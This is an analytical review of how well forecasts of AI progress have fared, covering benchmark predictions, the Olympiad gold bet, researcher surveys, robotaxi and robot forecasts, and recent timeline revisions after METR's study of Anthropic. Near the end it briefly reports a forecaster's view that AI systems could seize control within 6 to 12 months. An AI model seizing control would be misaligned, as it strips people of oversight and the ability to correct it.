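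Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the 2023 MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimates that combining two published methods would already have given 74.2% at the time. Steinhardt had correctly expected larger models to be the main source of the MMLU gains, but he forgot that developers would also train them on more data.

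A larger contest ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts and the rest "superforecasters", people with a proven record on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Before they learned of Minerva's result, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%.

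By the end of 2024, forecasters had long series of scores to extrapolate from, and they did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. On OSWorld, the forecast was 60%. Epoch AI called this fairly close when it thought the result was 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

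Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of software time horizons for 2026 looked clearly too low by early March. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but by the summer thought that prediction had arguably failed too.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano were arguing about whether AI would progress smoothly or in leaps, and looked for a question on which they would give different odds. They chose whether an AI could win gold at a Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano, who expected smooth progress, put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put it at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

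Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the last contest the forecasts covered. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. The result is weak evidence about whether AI capabilities generally advance in leaps. Progress towards gold was itself fairly smooth, since Google DeepMind's systems had scored one point short of it in 2024, although they took up to three days on a problem.

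### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of another 296 researchers and checks which milestones AI had met.

| Milestone | Date given a 50% chance in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | Mid-2020 | Unmet in January 2022 |
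| Beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker | Mid-2021 | Met in July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Missed |
| Beat the human benchmark on Atari games | Late 2033 | Met in March 2020 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US university mathematics contest | About 2050 | Met by late 2025 |

The laundry and Putnam dates use the original study's method of combining answers. Zhang and colleagues used a different method for the other rows, and the two methods can give dates that differ by years. The Putnam milestone was reached when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the top human score was 90.

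The researchers expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but it reached the poker and Atari milestones sooner. Forecasts made shortly before a milestone were not much more accurate. In 2019, five or six months before DeepMind announced its Atari result, respondents predicted that AI would reach that milestone in 2024.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the total number of milestones forecast with the number met. The 2016 answers implied that AI would meet about 3.9 milestones by January 2022, and it met two. This suggests the forecasts were too optimistic, but the uncertainty range was one to seven milestones, so chance could explain the difference. The comparison is also slightly unfair because respondents to Grace's survey estimated when a well-funded laboratory *could* meet a milestone within a year if it tried, and laboratories may not have tried to meet some of them.

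Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have shifted a lot, though no one has been able to score them. The median on Metaculus's main question was about fifty years away in 2020. By the end of 2024 it had moved up to 2031, and during 2025 it moved about two years later. If forecasters use all the available evidence, they shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move. A shift of nearly forty years, mostly in one direction, therefore suggests that they reacted slowly to each new model, although one question can't establish this. The question also requires the AI to assemble a model car, so the forecast depends partly on progress in robotics.

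### Cars, robots and radiologists

The best-known errors in the other direction concern machines that act in the physical world.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in one area |
| August 2016 | Ford: self-driving cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Argo AI, the company Ford had backed to build the system, closed in October 2022 |
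| April 2019 | Elon Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| June 2024 | Musk: at least 1,000 humanoid robots working in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Musk said in January 2026 that they were not yet doing factory work to any material extent |

Brin's forecast was partly right. Waymo let selected members of the public ride in its self-driving cars from April 2017, with an employee at the wheel. The forecast was about three years early only if it meant a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Expansion to other cities was delayed longer.

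Google, Ford and Tesla all had products to promote, so these dates are weak evidence of what a disinterested expert would have predicted. Sceptics also got dates wrong. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought the industry's dates absurd, wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and destination before 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

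In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did match doctors at reading some kinds of scan in that time, but US training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. Hinton's forecast about test performance was reasonable, but his advice wrongly assumed that radiologists' employment would fall as a result.

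### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) placed the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027. The authors later added a note that this was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and the other authors' medians as later in the 2020s or the early 2030s. If superhuman AI doesn't arrive in 2027, that alone won't show that their forecasts were wrong.

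The group then moved its dates later with the model it published in December 2025, and earlier three times in 2026.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

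The last row understates the change, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder of the two milestones. The August dates also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, while the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains April's revision. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that second change would bring the forecast date forward by about six months.

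These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty the forecasters had stated. In August, Lifland and colleagues published ranges as well as medians. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a two-year shift in the median does not necessarily mean the earlier forecast was wrong.

The group also compares actual progress with the 2027 scenario, and the results vary by measure. Early in 2026 it estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with coding uplift at only 17% of the predicted level and the leading laboratories' revenue at 80%. By August the overall estimate was 70–90%. In November Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

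### METR's estimate and the judgements behind it

The main cause of November's revision was METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed, based partly on scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

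METR's researchers then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the researchers' reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot check the most important step in the argument.

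Lifland and colleagues calculated from these two figures a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives almost the same answer, 2^0.8 = 1.74. The table shows the results of this formula for other values.

| Total speed-up | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the top of METR's range | 80% | 2.4 |
| 2, METR's central estimate | 80% | 1.7 |
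| 2 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 1.4, with all developers included | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3, the bottom of METR's range | 80% | 1.2 |

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had put the chance of 1.7 below 4%. If the true figure is near the bottom of the table, Greenblatt was right and the model missed by much less than it seems.

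Greenblatt had also said in advance what would change his forecast. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that working four times as fast at everything would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were working that fast, but if they were, his median for an Automated Coder would drop from four years away to about 1.3. Seven months later, METR's central estimate comes close to meeting that condition. In Cotra's rough calculation, which is higher still, doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Because researchers also need computing power for experiments, their work would have to go four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times by now, since the easier ideas are used up sooner.

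Lifland and colleagues are unsure what their model got wrong. They tried changing its parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion, and they called the analysis highly preliminary. One possible cause is how the model treats coding AI that falls just short of an Automated Coder. They also infer that each recent point gained on Epoch AI's index has added more to research speed than earlier points did. If so, a model fitted to the earlier relationship would forecast too little acceleration even if it predicted the index perfectly.

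Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then decided that people were revising their dates too quickly. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for *training* as a cause of the speed-up, but Tadepalli thinks more computing power for *experiments* is a likely cause. He also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI research to superhuman performance in fields where data are hard to collect, and METR's evidence doesn't bear on that step.

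Other forecasters revised their timelines anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although in December 2025 he had predicted that human-level continual learning alone would take 5 to 10 years. Christiano, who had put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold below 8%, now thinks AI systems could seize control within 6 to 12 months.

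### Where the errors come from

Steinhardt's contest is the best evidence that the type of ability matters, because the same forecasters answered all four questions at the same time. They expected too little progress in mathematics and general knowledge and slightly too much in resistance to deliberately altered pictures. Forecasts about laundry and factory robots fit the same pattern. Four benchmarks are a small sample, though. The surprises on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad also all came from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than three independent errors would be.

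Forecasters have overestimated real-world use in some areas and underestimated it in others. They overestimated it for self-driving cars and radiology, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators can limit use. But Cotra expected the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue to reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion. A starting figure that was too low may explain part of that miss. Software can also sell subscriptions with far less reliability than a driverless car needs, if users can check its output.

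Knowing the field helped on AI questions at least in 2022, when experts forecast more accurately than superforecasters. Some of that advantage may have come from hearing about Minerva sooner. The advantage also disappears when experts have a product to sell.

The famous cases exaggerate how badly forecasts have turned out, because people retell the ones that failed. An earlier review of Metaculus's AI questions, most of them little known, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected *more* progress than occurred.

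Scoring forecasts before all their dates have passed adds another bias. Suppose researchers expect ten milestones in 2030, but five arrive in 2025 and five in 2035. Their forecasts are right on average, but someone who checks in 2026 will see only the five milestones that arrived five years early. The Atari and Putnam results are examples of this. The count by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem because it compares the number of milestones expected by a fixed date with the number met. It suggests that forecasts were slightly too optimistic, but it stops in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT.
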